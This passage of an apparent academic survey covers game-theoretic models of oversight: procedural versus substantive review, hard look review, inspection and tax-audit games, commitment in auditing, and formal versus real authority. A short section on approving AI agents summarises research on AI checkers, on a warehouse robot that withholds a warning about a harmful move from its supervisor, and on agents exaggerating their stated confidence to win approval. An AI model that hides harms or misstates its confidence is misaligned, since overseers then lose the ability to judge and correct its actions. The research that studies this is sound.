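The agent in this model first chooses between high and low effort, then learns which of three situations it faces, and then makes its decision. Suppose it regulates chemicals. The right strictness for a rule is 0 if the chemical is harmless, 1 if it is mildly harmful and 3 if it is dangerous, and the agent can pick any of these three levels. Of the chemicals that come up, 30% are harmless, 60% are mildly harmful and 10% are dangerous.

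The agent wants the right level of strictness, and the overseer wants a level lower by a fixed amount b, its bias. In Turner's 2019 model, neither party's preferred outcome depended on the facts. Here, even a biased overseer wants stricter rules for more dangerous chemicals, so the agent's knowledge is useful to both.

Losses are squared distances, as before. Outcomes scatter around the strictness the agent picks, with a variance of 0.5 if the agent was careful and 1.5 if it was careless. Being careful adds 1.5 to the agent's loss. If the overseer overturns the rule, outcomes centre on 0 with the careless variance of 1.5, and a reversal penalty adds 0.1 to the agent's loss.

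### When the overseer sees only the effort

As in the 2019 model, the agent gains nothing by compromising on a decision that the overseer can't see. It always picks the right level, so the decision uses all of the agent's knowledge.

Let b be 1.2. If the overseer upholds, the rule is always 1.2 stricter than it would like, so its loss is 1.44 plus the variance, or 1.94 for careful work and 2.94 for careless work. If it overturns, a strictness of 0 is too high by 1.2 for a harmless chemical, too high by 0.2 for a mild one and too low by 1.8 for a dangerous one. The average loss from these errors is 0.78, and the variance brings the total to 2.28. The overseer therefore upholds careful work and overturns careless work.

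The agent loses 2.0 by being careful (0.5 from the variance and 1.5 from taking care). If it were careless, the overseer would reverse its decision and it would lose 3.1, so it is careful. Without review it would be careless, because it would lose only 1.5 if its careless work took effect.

To find which overseers behave this way, let m and d be the probabilities of a mild and a dangerous chemical, s the right strictness for a dangerous one, and V(e) the variance at effort e, where e is 0 for careless work and 1 for careful work. The overseer upholds when

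**b ≤ (m + s²d + V(0) − V(e)) / (2(m + sd))**

For careless work the limit is 1.5/1.8, or about 0.83. Careful work adds V(0) − V(1) = 1 to the numerator, which raises the limit to about 1.39. An overseer with a bias below 0.83 shows perfect deference, one between 0.83 and 1.39 shows conditional deference, and one above 1.39 shows perfect scepticism. (Turner's online appendix prints these inequalities in several orders, but only this one follows from the overseer's rule.)

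Under perfect deference, the agent is careful only if the effort required is at most 1, the amount by which care reduces the variance. Under conditional deference, it is careful even if the effort required is as high as 2.6, because it would also lose the decision if it were careless. Under perfect scepticism, it is never careful.

### When the overseer also sees the decision

Now suppose the same overseer, with a bias of 1.2, can read the rule. It sees careful work and a strictness of 1, and if the agent is honest, it can conclude that the chemical is mild. For a mild chemical it would like a strictness of −0.2, so the fallback of 0 is nearly ideal. Its loss is 1.94 if it upholds the rule and 1.54 if it overturns it, so it overturns the rule because the agent's honest choice revealed that the chemical is mild.

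Honesty survives only if the overseer would uphold a strictness of 1 even when it knows that the chemical is mild. That requires

b ≤ (1 + V(0) − V(e)) / 2

which is 0.5 for careless work and 1 for careful work. An overseer with a bias of 0.4, for example, loses 1.66 by upholding a careless rule for a mild chemical and 1.86 by overturning it. It has no use for the information, so the agent can safely reveal it.

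At the other extreme, the overseer rejects strict rules even for chemicals it knows to be dangerous. An overseer with a bias of 2 wants a strictness of 1 for a dangerous chemical. Its loss would be 4.5 if it upheld a careful rule of 3 and 2.5 if it overturned the rule. The agent therefore picks 0 for every chemical, and the overseer upholds that because the fallback would also have delivered 0. Even when the agent finds out that a chemical is dangerous, it acts as if it hadn't. Turner calls this pooling to placate. In the example, it happens when the overseer's bias is above 1.5 for careless work and above about 1.67 for careful work.

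Between these extremes, the overseer accepts a strict rule for a dangerous chemical but not a moderate rule for a mild one. The overseer at 1.2 is in this position. An agent with a mild chemical knows that the overseer will overturn a strictness of 1, so it picks 0, which is closer to 1 than 3 is. It still picks 3 for dangerous chemicals, and the overseer upholds that choice because its loss would be 4.74 from overturning and at most 2.94 from upholding. Turner calls this obfuscating to appease. An overseer who sees a 0 can't tell whether the chemical is harmless or mild, but it wants no rule in either case.

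The agent no longer does best by hiding a mild problem if the next strictness up is close enough. Suppose dangerous chemicals need a strictness of only 1.8 and the overseer's bias is 0.7. Suppose also that care now lowers the variance only to 1.2, so the agent doesn't find care worth 1.5. With a mild chemical, the agent is 0.8 away from the right answer if it picks 1.8 and 1 away if it picks 0, so it would rather exaggerate the problem than hide it.

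Whether it can do so depends on how common dangerous chemicals are. If 60% of chemicals are dangerous and 10% are mild, an overseer that sees a strictness of 1.8 knows there is only a one-in-seven chance that the agent is exaggerating. Its loss from upholding the rule is 0.74 plus the variance, and its loss from overturning it is 1.05 plus the variance, so it upholds every strict rule.

If 60% of chemicals are mild and 10% are dangerous, the agent can't keep exaggerating every mild case, because the overseer would overturn every strict rule. But then the agent would stop exaggerating, every strict rule would be for a dangerous chemical, and the overseer would want to uphold them all. The only stable outcome is for both sides to randomize. The agent exaggerates in about one mild case in 18, which leaves the overseer indifferent between upholding and overturning a strict rule, and the overseer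 overturns about 78% of them. Most of the rules it overturns are for dangerous chemicals, and at a bias of 0.7 it would have preferred to keep those rules if it had known.

### Which kind of review gets more effort

The table gives the agent's behaviour and the overseer's loss for five levels of bias. It uses the main example, in which dangerous chemicals need a strictness of 3 and taking care lowers the agent's payoff by 1.5.

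| Overseer's bias (b) | Agent under procedural review | Overseer's loss | Agent under substantive review | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | careless and honest | 1.66 | careless and honest | 1.66 |
| 0.7 | careless and honest | 1.99 | careful and honest | 0.99 |
| 1.2 | careful and honest | 1.94 | careless, hides mild cases | 2.10 |
| 1.6 | careless, loses every decision | 2.68 | careful, hides mild cases | 1.74 |
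| 2.0 | careless, loses every decision | 3.40 | careless, always picks 0 | 3.40 |

At 1.2, letting the overseer see the decision removes the agent's reason to be careful. Careful work kept the overseer from overturning the rule under procedural review, but under substantive review the agent can prevent that by choosing a strictness the overseer will accept, and its effort doesn't affect the verdict. The overseer gains from getting 0 for mild chemicals but loses more from careless work.

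The agent is also slightly worse off, with a loss of 2.1 instead of 2.0. Anyone who only wants the right strictness and doesn't bear the cost of care would be far worse off, with their loss rising from 0.5 to 2.1.

At 0.7 the comparison goes the other way. When this overseer can't see the decision, it is too lenient to overturn careless work, because on average it prefers the agent's honest choices to the fallback. When it can see the decision, it can overturn only the careless rules for mild chemicals, which it would uphold if the agent had been careful. Effort therefore lets the agent be honest about mild chemicals, which is worth 0.6 to it. The agent also gains 1 from steadier outcomes, and together these gains exceed the 1.5 it loses by making the effort. At 1.6, effort lets the agent be strict about dangerous chemicals. Turner finds more generally that under substantive review, an agent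 that makes a high effort can match its decisions to the facts even under some overseers too biased for a careless agent to do so.

Seeing the decision also keeps a hostile overseer from making the agent give up on care. If taking care lowered the agent's payoff by only 0.8, an overseer at 2 with substantive review would get careful rules with a strictness of 0 and have a loss of 2.40. Under procedural review, the same agent would expect to lose whatever it did, so it would be careless, and the overseer would still have a loss of 3.40.

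So in this example, the overseer does better by seeing less only if its bias is between 1 and about 1.33. Even there, the cost of care has to be right:

| Cost of care to the agent | Loss under procedural review (b = 1.2) | Loss under substantive review (b = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.94 (careful) | 1.10 (careful) |
| 1.5 | 1.94 (careful) | 2.10 (careless) |
| 3.0 | 2.28 (careless) | 2.10 (careless) |

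If care takes little effort, the agent is careful under both kinds of review, and the overseer may as well use what it can see. If care takes a great deal of effort, the agent is careless under both. Procedural review is better only between these extremes, where it alone makes the agent careful. Even there, the gain in steadiness must be larger than what the overseer loses on mild chemicals, which is m(2b − 1). In this example the loss is 0.84 and the gain is 1.

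### When review distorts the decision itself

Exaggeration can make the overseer regret seeing the decision even if the agent's effort doesn't change. In the version where 60% of chemicals are dangerous and need a strictness of 1.8, the agent is careless under both kinds of review. Under procedural review it is honest, and the overseer at 0.7 upholds everything and loses 1.99. Under substantive review the agent writes strict rules even for mild cases, so the overseer, who wants less regulation than the agent, gets more than under procedural review and loses 2.17.

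This overseer would be better off without review, because an unreviewed agent would also have been honest. Patty and Turner (2021), in *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking*, analyse that possibility in a related model, where an expert recommends a policy and an overseer with different goals accepts or rejects it. They find that review can lead the expert to make what they call pathological choices, which leave it less accountable to the overseer's wishes than it would be without review. In some of these situations the overseer does best not to review. Whether that happens depends on how far the two sides' preferences agree, how much the decision matters and how uncertain the right choice is.

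The chemicals example shows how much the last of these can matter. When dangerous chemicals are common, rejecting strict rules is too risky for the overseer, so the agent exaggerates every mild case. The overseer rejects most strict rules when dangerous chemicals are rare, and the agent then seldom exaggerates.

Turner concludes in the appendix that an overseer facing an agent who exaggerates always does better under procedural review. That seems too strong, because the proof assumes that the agent exaggerates in every mild case, while the result also covers situations in which it does so only some of the time. In the version with 60% mild and 10% dangerous chemicals, if care costs 0.2, the agent is careful under both kinds of review, and the overseer loses 1.69 under procedural review and about 1.57 under substantive review. If care costs 0.8, only procedural review makes the agent careful,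 and the overseer loses 1.69 under it and 1.82 under substantive review. When exaggeration is only occasional, the comparison therefore depends on effort, as it does when the agent hides mild cases.

### What a costly explanation reveals

In Turner's model, the agent's effort gives no information about the chemical, because the agent chooses how much effort to make before learning which kind of chemical it has. If an agent does its visible work after learning the facts, the amount of work may reveal something about them.

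Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, uses this idea to explain an odd feature of American law. When judges review an expert agency's rule, they mostly ask whether the agency has explained it well, not whether it is a good rule. Lawyers call this hard look review. But a judge who can't evaluate a rule about coal-fired power plants will have just as much trouble evaluating a technical explanation of it, and some critics consider this kind of review meaningless theatre.

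Judges do examine the agency's record closely. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld an EPA rule on new coal-fired plants in a 110-page opinion, with about 45 pages on the agency's evidence and arguments. Judge Wald wrote that the court had given the record "as hard a look as mortal judges can probably give".

Stephenson answers that the court can learn from an explanation it doesn't understand. A thorough, polished explanation takes a lot of staff time, and an agency will spend that time only on a rule it values highly. If the court tends to like the rules that the agency likes most, the effort is evidence in the rule's favour. Economists have explained some advertising in the same way. An expensive campaign may contain no facts about the product, but it pays off only if customers come back, so it shows that the company expects them to.

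Suppose that half of an agency's rules are worth 6 to it and the other half are worth 2. The court gains 3 from upholding a rule that is good by the court's standards and loses 4 from upholding a bad one. Three-quarters of the rules the agency values at 6 are good, but only a quarter of those it values at 2 are. The court would lose 0.5 on average by upholding a rule, so without more information it would overturn every rule.

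Now suppose the court upholds only rules whose explanations cost the agency slightly more than 2 to produce. The agency won't spend that on a rule worth 2, but it will on a rule worth 6, which leaves it nearly 4 ahead. The court gains 1.25 on average from each rule it upholds, and the agency gets half its rules through instead of none. The court doesn't need the power to commit, because after seeing the explanation it still prefers to uphold rules with elaborate explanations and overturn those with thin ones, which would lose it 2.25 on average if upheld.

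The threat is weaker if the court would have upheld the rules anyway. Suppose the court loses only 2 by upholding a bad rule. It then gains 0.5 on average by upholding every rule, and would gain about 0.88 by upholding only the well-explained ones. But if agencies habitually explain nothing, the court has no reason to think worse of an unexplained rule and will uphold it. The court gets explanations only if everyone already expects it to treat an unexplained rule as weak.

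The argument assumes that the rules the agency values most tend to be better for the court too. If the two were unrelated, the court would learn nothing from an elaborate explanation, and if they were negatively related, an elaborate explanation would be evidence against the rule. The argument also assumes that the court can tell roughly how much effort an explanation took. An agency with a large staff that can produce explanations easily could get weak rules past a court that didn't know this.

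The content of the explanation doesn't matter in this theory, which has the uncomfortable implication that the pages might help nobody. The court believes the agency because it spent time writing them. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, by contrast, visible effort improves the rule. If each page took half as much time to write, an agency would need twice as many pages to send the same signal. Stephenson doesn't claim that signalling is the only purpose of requiring explanations, or even the main one, and a court that could follow part of the reasoning would learn from that too.

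The same logic may apply to White House review, although reviewers there know much more about cost-benefit analysis than judges do. Stephenson notes that their staff is small for the task and that the agencies have far more resources. Eric Posner had suggested in 2001 that even an uninformative cost-benefit analysis could, if it was expensive, show the President how much an agency valued a rule.

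### Evidence from outsiders

Review can also draw information from people other than the agent. In Gailmard and Patty's (2017) model, interest groups contribute evidence to the agency's decision.

Court review can give interest groups a reason to gather evidence. Suppose an industry group can spend 1 on a study that may show a planned rule to be a mistake, and would gain 5 if the rule failed. If the agency wants the rule whatever the study finds, and nobody reviews its decision, the study is a waste of money. But if a court will overturn a rule that is contradicted by the evidence presented to the court, the group will pay for the study when it sees more than a one-in-five chance of finding such evidence. The agency knows that the court will see the study, so it has reason to take the study seriously or drop the rule.

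This kind of review works only if the court understands the evidence well enough to notice a contradiction. It also produces evidence only where someone stands to gain from it. An industry that would save 5 pays for a study, while a thousand households that would each lose 0.05 probably won't pay for an opposing one.

### An overseer that cannot look away

An overseer with a bias of 1.2 would like to promise the agent that it will judge only the effort and ignore the decision. If the agent believed this, it would be careful and honest, and the overseer would lose 1.94 instead of 2.10. But once the agent has carefully chosen a rule of strictness 1, the overseer can reduce its own loss by 0.40 if it overturns the rule. The agent expects this, so it picks a strictness of 0 and isn't careful.

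The promise fails for the same reason as a threat to reject mediocre work, so the overseer gains from ignorance only if the ignorance is real. Turner concludes that some overseers would do better under institutions that direct them to review procedure and bar them from judging substance. A judge who can't follow the chemistry needs no such rule, but one who can may be told not to "substitute its judgment for that of the agency", as the Supreme Court put it in *Overton Park* (1971). That instruction works only if the judge is willing to obey it.

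More expertise can therefore both help and hurt an overseer. The expert staff that Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson recommended for overseers can probably tell what a rule will do, as well as how much work went into it. Knowing what the rule will do would be a second advantage for the overseer at 0.7, but for the overseer at 1.2 it might cancel the advantage of knowing how much work went into it.

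The agent may also choose to show the overseer its decision. Under procedural review, a careless agent expects to be overturned, and showing the decision lets it avoid this. If it picked 0, the overseer has no reason to overturn, and if it picked 3, the overseer will infer that the chemical is dangerous and uphold the rule. In the main example, the agent still prefers to be careful, because its loss is 2.0 if it is careful and 2.1 if it is careless and then shows the decision. If being careful added 1.7 to its loss instead of 1.5, it would be careless, and the overseer's loss would return to 2.10. To keep the benefit of not knowing the decision, such an overseer would have to be unable to understand it even when the agent wanted to explain it.

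## When checking is costly and cannot be promised

The overseers in the earlier models see at least part of the agent's work without spending resources to check it. In practice, checking takes staff time, and a tax office can look closely at only a small share of the returns it receives. An overseer would rather not spend staff time checking work it expects to be good, but the agent has little reason to do good work if it expects no check.

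In this situation, the agent doubts that the overseer will find out when its work is bad, though it may believe that the overseer would overturn the work after finding out.

### The inspection game

Suppose an agent either works or shirks and an overseer either checks or doesn't, with neither knowing the other's choice. The agent loses 2 if it works and 10 if it shirks and is checked. The overseer loses 1 whenever it checks and 5 if shirking goes undetected. If it detects the shirking, it can put things right at no further loss.

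| The agent | The overseer | Overseer's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | doesn't check | 0 | 2 |
| works | checks | 1 | 2 |
| shirks | doesn't check | 5 | 0 |
| shirks | checks | 1 | 10 |

No row of this table is stable. If the agent is sure to work, the overseer saves 1 by not checking. But if the overseer is sure not to check, the agent saves 2 by shirking. The overseer would then want to check, and the agent would go back to working.

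In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. The agent randomises only if working and shirking cost it the same on average. Working costs 2, and shirking costs 10 times the probability of a check, so the overseer must check 20% of the time. The overseer must also be indifferent between checking and not checking. Checking costs it 1, and not checking costs it 5 times the probability of shirking, so the agent must shirk 20% of the time.

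The rate of shirking therefore depends on the overseer's costs, and the rate of checking depends on the agent's. If the penalty doubles to 20, the overseer checks only 10% of the time, and the agent still shirks 20% of the time. Undetected shirking rises from 16% of cases to 18% because the overseer checks less often. Halving the cost of a check would work better, reducing shirking to 10%. Doubling the harm that the overseer suffers from undetected shirking would also work better than raising the penalty.

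The overseer loses 1 on average, the same as if it checked every time. If it could commit to checking slightly more than 20% of the time, the agent would always work, and the overseer would lose only about 0.2. But it can't keep that promise, because once the agent has decided to work, checking only adds to the overseer's loss.

Commitment also determines whether heavy penalties reduce the overseer's loss. With a penalty of 20, an overseer that could commit would need to check only about 10% of the time, and its loss would fall to 0.1. Without commitment, the overseer still loses 1, however large the penalty.

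Checking is worthwhile only if the result could change the overseer's decision. In the earlier example of the careless report, an overseer with a fallback worth 3 would accept even careless work, so it would gain nothing by reading the report. With a fallback worth 5 and free reading, the agent took care and the overseer got 9. Suppose instead that reading costs 0.5. The overseer gains 1 by replacing a careless report, worth 4, with the fallback, so it is willing to read only if at least half of all reports are careless. In equilibrium, the agent is careless half the time, the overseer reads 80% of the reports, and its payoff is 6.5, which is 2.5 less than when reading was free.

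### Tax returns and empty threats

An influential early version of this game is about income tax. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) objected that most economists studying tax evasion looked only at the taxpayer and treated the chance of an audit as fixed. Those economists followed Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, and work in that tradition often recommended very high fines with very little detection.

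In a model Reinganum and Wilde published in 1985, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, chose its own audit policy, announced it in advance and was bound by it. The 1986 article excludes such announcements as "empty threats", because the IRS would want to depart from its policy once the returns were in, and taxpayers would expect this. In the 1986 model, taxpayers file their returns first, and the IRS then decides which to audit to maximize its revenue after audit costs.

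Every taxpayer has either a high or a low income. Some taxpayers always report honestly, while strategic ones report whatever leaves them better off. The IRS has no reason to audit anyone who reports a high income, so it only has to decide how many low-income reports to audit.

For example, suppose that half of taxpayers have high incomes and half of taxpayers, whatever their income, are strategic. A high earner saves 10 in tax by reporting a low income. Each audit costs the IRS 4, and auditing a false report brings in 20, made up of the unpaid tax and a fine of 10. The IRS therefore breaks even on audits when one in five low-income reports is false, which happens when half of the strategic high earners cheat. If these taxpayers don't mind risk, they are indifferent between cheating and reporting honestly when the IRS audits half of low-income reports.

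| Case | Strategic high earners who cheat | Low-income reports audited | All returns audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| Fine rises from 10 to 20 | 31% | 33% | 19% |
| Cost of an audit rises from 4 to 5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Strategic share rises from 50% to 75% | 33% | 50% | 31% |

In this model, a higher fine reduces both cheating and audits. In the plain inspection game, a higher fine didn't reduce cheating, because the overseer didn't collect it. Here the IRS keeps the fine, so a higher fine makes auditing more profitable, and the IRS is willing to audit even when there is less cheating.

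When audits cost more, taxpayers cheat more and, oddly, the IRS audits more. It still audits half of the low-income reports, but the extra cheating increases the number of those reports.

The last row bears on a worry of the IRS commissioner at the time, who believed that fewer people were complying with tax law out of habit and more were weighing their chances. In the model, this shift changes neither revenue nor the total amount of cheating, because strategic taxpayers each cheat less often as they become more numerous. Graetz and colleagues call this conclusion provocative and warn against basing policy on it, partly because a limited audit budget could change the result.

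It also fails if strategic taxpayers are rare. In this example, when they make up less than a quarter of the population, all the high earners among them cheat and the IRS audits nobody. Most taxpayers are then honest, so too few low-income reports are false for audits to recover their cost.

### When the overseer writes the contract

The IRS in this model takes tax rates and fines as given, but a principal that hires an agent can also choose the terms. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) studied a principal whose agent knows its own production cost and may exaggerate it to get paid more. In the standard theory without audits, a low-cost agent earns extra pay, called an information rent, because the principal has to make honesty as attractive as exaggeration. To keep this rent down, the principal orders less from high-cost agents than it would if it knew their costs.

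Khalil found that when the principal can audit but can't commit to doing so, the agent earns no rent, whether its cost is high or low. A high-cost agent produces more than it would if the principal knew its cost, and the principal audits more often than it would if it could commit.

A small example suggests why. Suppose an agent's cost per unit is either 1 or 2, and the principal pays whatever cost the agent claims. On an order of 10 units, a low-cost agent that claims a cost of 2 is overpaid by 10. If an audit costs 4 and exposing the lie recovers the overpayment and a fine of 10, the principal is willing to audit once 20% of high-cost claims are false. On an order of 15 units, exposing a lie brings in 25, so the principal is willing to audit once 16% are false. A larger order therefore makes checking credible at a lower rate of lying, but the principal buys more than it would otherwise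 want and audits 60% of high-cost claims instead of 50%.

The example also suggests why the agent earns no rent. A principal that could commit might pay honest low-cost agents a little extra, because it could then deter lying with fewer audits. Without commitment, each audit recovers its cost on average, so the principal gains nothing by needing fewer of them. It must still tolerate some lying, and Khalil describes the main trade-off as between efficiency and noncompliance, rather than between efficiency and rent as in the standard theory.

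### Which promise matters

A principal with full commitment makes several promises at once. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), for example, the principal commits both to carrying out costly checks, even though they will never catch anyone lying, and to penalizing anyone they did catch. In some models where examining evidence is free, the principal does just as well without commitment, because it isn't tempted to skip checks to avoid their cost. Other work considers the promises separately.

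Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, asked what happens if the principal can't commit to what it will do after an audit, or after the agent declines one. The agent might be a manager who knows what a project needs but wants to spend more, with the company as the principal. The manager decides whether to ask for an audit, and the company always carries it out, so its commitment to checking isn't in doubt.

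If audits are cheap enough, the company's best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause. A manager can spend freely up to the limit, and one who needs much more can ask for an audit and receive the efficient amount. Real budgets often work like this. Germany, for example, limits government deficits but allows exceptions, with parliament's approval, for natural disasters and other emergencies outside the government's control.

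If audits are more expensive, the company may do better by auditing only managers with middling needs and letting those with the greatest needs skip the audit. Suppose a middling project needs 6, a large one needs 7.5, and managers always want to spend 1 more than the project needs. A manager with a middling project wants 7 and would get 6 after an audit, so he would rather claim a large project if that brought 7.5 without an audit. The company can prevent this by giving 8 to anyone who claims a large project, because he likes 8 no better than 6 when he wants 7. But once a manager has made that claim, the company would rather give 7.5. The plan fails because managers with middling projects expect this and claim large ones.

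Halac and Yared prove that if auditing is worthwhile at all, a company that cannot make such promises does best with the escape clause. This may help explain why escape clauses are so common.

In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) separated the promise to inspect from the promise about what happens after the inspection. In the model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing how strict a limit the firm can tolerate. The firm says what it needs, and the regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the truth. The regulator can't use fines or payments, and the firm can always refuse the limit and shut down, which gives both sides a payoff of 0.

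A regulator that can fully commit gives the cleanest firms a common limit without inspecting them. It inspects firms in the middle some of the time and rewards truthful ones with a looser limit than they need. It excludes the dirtiest firms if including them isn't worthwhile. Once it has inspected a firm, however, the regulator would prefer not to grant the looser limit it promised.

A regulator that can commit only to limits can still make its inspections credible. Suppose the regulator gets 10 if the firm operates at the limit it truly needs, and an inspection costs 1. If the regulator believes a firm's claim to need a loose limit, it would rather grant the limit and get 10 than inspect first and get 9. But if it has committed to imposing an impossibly strict limit on any firm that makes this claim and isn't inspected, it will inspect, because otherwise the firm would refuse the limit and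 the regulator would get 0. Ahmadzadeh shows that with such commitments the regulator does as well as one with full commitment that must either always or never inspect firms making a given claim.

A regulator that can commit only to inspections never does better than this and may do worse. It may want to shut out the dirtiest firms, but once such a firm has applied, the regulator is tempted to offer it a limit the firm can accept. To remove this temptation, the regulator has to inspect some dirty firms that it would otherwise shut out. If it wouldn't want to shut out any firms, the two kinds of commitment are equally good.

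A similar device would work in the inspection game. Suppose a rule voided any work the overseer hadn't checked, and losing the work would lower the overseer's payoff by more than 1. The overseer would then check every time, and the agent would always work. The overseer would still lose 1, as it does when both sides randomise, but a principal that loses from shirking but not from checking would be better off.

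### Hints and reputations

An overseer who commits in advance to a rate of checking can't adjust it to what they later learn about the case. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models this tradeoff for a stakeholder who relies on a company's auditor and can pay to verify a clean audit report. In one version, the stakeholder commits to a level of verification before the auditor starts work. In the other, the stakeholder can't commit but sees a private signal about the case before deciding how closely to look.

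Adding a warning sign to the inspection game shows how close this choice can be. Suppose the sign appears in half of all shirked work and 10% of honest work. An overseer that can't commit will check 40% of the work with the sign and none of the rest. The agent then shirks a little under 5% of the time, and the overseer loses about 0.24. An overseer that commits to a rate of checking and ignores the sign loses 0.2, slightly less. But if the sign appears in only 5% of honest work, the overseer that can't commit loses about 0.12, less than the one that ignores the sign. An overseer that could both commit and use the sign would do better than either.

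Cheaper checks reduce shirking in the one-off game, but they can increase it when the overseer is deciding whom to trust in future. In *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025), an administrator funds an agency that may be reliably honest or strategic, and monitors it less once confident enough that it is honest. If a check costs 1 and can prevent a loss of 5, that confidence threshold is 80%.

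Suppose the administrator starts out only 50% sure that the agency is honest. One clean inspection raises its confidence to 80% only if a strategic agency does the work just a quarter of the time. If a strategic agency did the work more often, a clean result would be weaker evidence of honesty. If the cost of a check falls to 0.5, the administrator keeps checking until it is 90% sure, and a strategic agency does the work only 11% of the time. The administrator still gains, because it spends less on checks and is less likely to trust an agency that diverts the money.

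### Approving what AI agents do

Some recent models of people or programs that check AI agents depend on the same promises. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one AI model to check another's answers, which leads to a version of the inspection game. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for bad answers reduces checking and doesn't change how often the answers are bad, so they keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) includes a case in which the principal commits to payments but not to inspections, and looks for contracts under which the agent will still believe an announced probability of inspection. In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, the human can't credibly promise to act on a warning. In one example, a warehouse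 robot knows that its next move would do harm worth 840, but its supervisor thinks harm is only 30% likely and expects an average gain of 49. The robot doesn't ask her, because asking is costly and she would let it go ahead anyway. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, instead assume that the overseer can commit to a rule for approving actions based on the AI's stated confidence. Their rule rejects some stated confidence levels that would justify approval if honest, because accepting them would encourage less reliable agents to exaggerate.

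### Auditing Italian employers

It is difficult to measure how much a real overseer loses by being unable to commit, because researchers rarely see the same overseer with and without that ability. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, estimated the loss for INPS, the Italian social security institute. INPS checks whether employers have paid labour taxes, which come to about 40% of most workers' gross pay. An employer caught underreporting owes the missing tax plus a fine of 33% of that amount. The data cover 474,645 audits from 2000 to 2005, of which the researchers used the 176,230 that INPS had started at its own discretion to look for underreporting.

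Their test works because auditors who can't commit will go wherever an audit looks most rewarding. If builders were easier to catch than shopkeepers, auditors would switch to builders, who would then cheat less, until the difference disappeared. Whatever the auditors are trying to maximize should therefore be equal across all the groups they audit.

In a standard model by Border and Sobel, an authority that can commit to an audit plan does best by auditing only firms that report less than a certain amount, and auditing them often enough that none of them cheats. It would keep paying for audits that never caught anyone. INPS auditors, by contrast, found underreporting in 40% of their audits of small firms (those declaring ten or fewer workers) and 54% of those of larger firms.

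Industry and the number of declared workers explained only 1.4% of the variation in whether audits of the small firms succeeded, though the amount of tax recovered did vary with the number of workers. Di Porto and colleagues conclude that the auditors behave as if they can't commit and are trying to catch as many cheats as possible, whatever the sums involved.

This evidence is weaker than it may look. A low percentage is normal when predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and the differences between groups of small firms were jointly statistically significant. Small transport firms were about 26 percentage points more likely to be caught than small energy and water firms. The test also fits larger firms poorly, since audits succeeded noticeably more often in some industries, especially finance and insurance. Some audits of larger firms may take more work than others, but the data can't show whether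 they do.

To estimate the value of commitment, Di Porto and colleagues fitted a model of the game to the data. They then calculated how much INPS would collect if it made the same number of audits but could commit to a plan like Border and Sobel's. The table gives the average revenue, in the model's units, from firms that are willing to cheat:

| Workers declared | If every firm paid in full | Without commitment | With commitment |
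|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1.57 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| 11–25 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 6.80 |
| 26–50 | 16.08 | 15.26 | 15.78 |

Commitment would raise about 11% more from these firms in the smallest class and about 4% or less in the other two. Many other firms pay in full regardless, and Di Porto and colleagues estimate the overall gain at around 5%.

That gain seems small beside the inspection game, where commitment removed four-fifths of the overseer's loss, because Italian firms already pay most of these taxes. In the model, 62% of firms in the smallest class are honest, and the others declare about 83% of what they should. Commitment would still recover about three-fifths of the missing revenue in each class.

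Some of this gain may come from a change of goal, since the comparison replaces auditors who try to catch as many cheats as possible with a plan chosen for its revenue. Auditors who pursued revenue without commitment might do worse than the ones INPS has. In a numerical example by Di Porto and colleagues, auditors who maximise the number of cheats caught bring in 3% more revenue than auditors who go after the largest sums. Auditors who go after large sums are drawn to firms that report a lot, while the committed plan concentrates on firms that report little. An overseer whose goal differs from its principal's can therefore make up for part of the missing commitment, as the biased overseer does in Turner's model. Other theorists have proposed delegating audits for this reason.

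The estimate also assumes that firms act as if being caught would cost them more than six times the amount they hid. The model needs this assumption to match the data, because INPS audits only about 2% of small firms a year and the fine is 33%, so a firm that cared only about money would cheat far more than these firms do. If the firms are instead honest for reasons unrelated to audits, a better audit plan would probably bring in less than the model predicts. The calculation also holds the size of each firm fixed, although employers might hire fewer workers if they had to pay tax on all of them.

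## When the promise needed is not to overturn

In the inspection game, both sides know in advance what shirking is, and the agent shirks less if it expects more checks. But often the agent's job is to find out what should be done. An overseer who investigates the same question may find an answer it likes better and overrule the agent, which gives the agent less reason to investigate. This overseer would like to promise to leave the agent's decision alone.

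### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors may have the right to reject a manager's plan, but a board that knows much less than the manager will usually approve it. The manager then has real authority without formal authority.

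In their model, the principal is its own overseer. It and the agent face several projects that look alike until someone investigates, and some are so bad that neither would pick one blindly. The agent learns what the projects are worth with probability e, which depends on its effort. The overseer also investigates, and learns the same thing with probability E. An informed overseer picks its own favourite project, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favourite, and the overseer accepts because that project is better than none. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

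Let B be the overseer's gain from its own favourite and αB its gain from the agent's favourite, where α is closer to 1 the more the two sides' aims agree. The overseer's expected payoff is

**EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of investigating**

The agent gains b from its own favourite, but its effort matters only if the overseer learns nothing. It therefore raises e until the disutility of a further unit equals the expected gain, (1 − E)b. The more likely the overseer is to be informed, the less the agent works.

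Suppose B and b are both 30, the agent's favourite is worth 25 to the overseer, and each side's cost is 25 times the square of its probability of being informed. The agent's effort then satisfies 50e = 30(1 − E) and the overseer's satisfies 50E = 30 − 25e, so E = 0.43 and e = 0.34. The table also shows the results if the overseer is so busy that its cost of investigating doubles, and if the agent's favourite is worth only 10 to the overseer.

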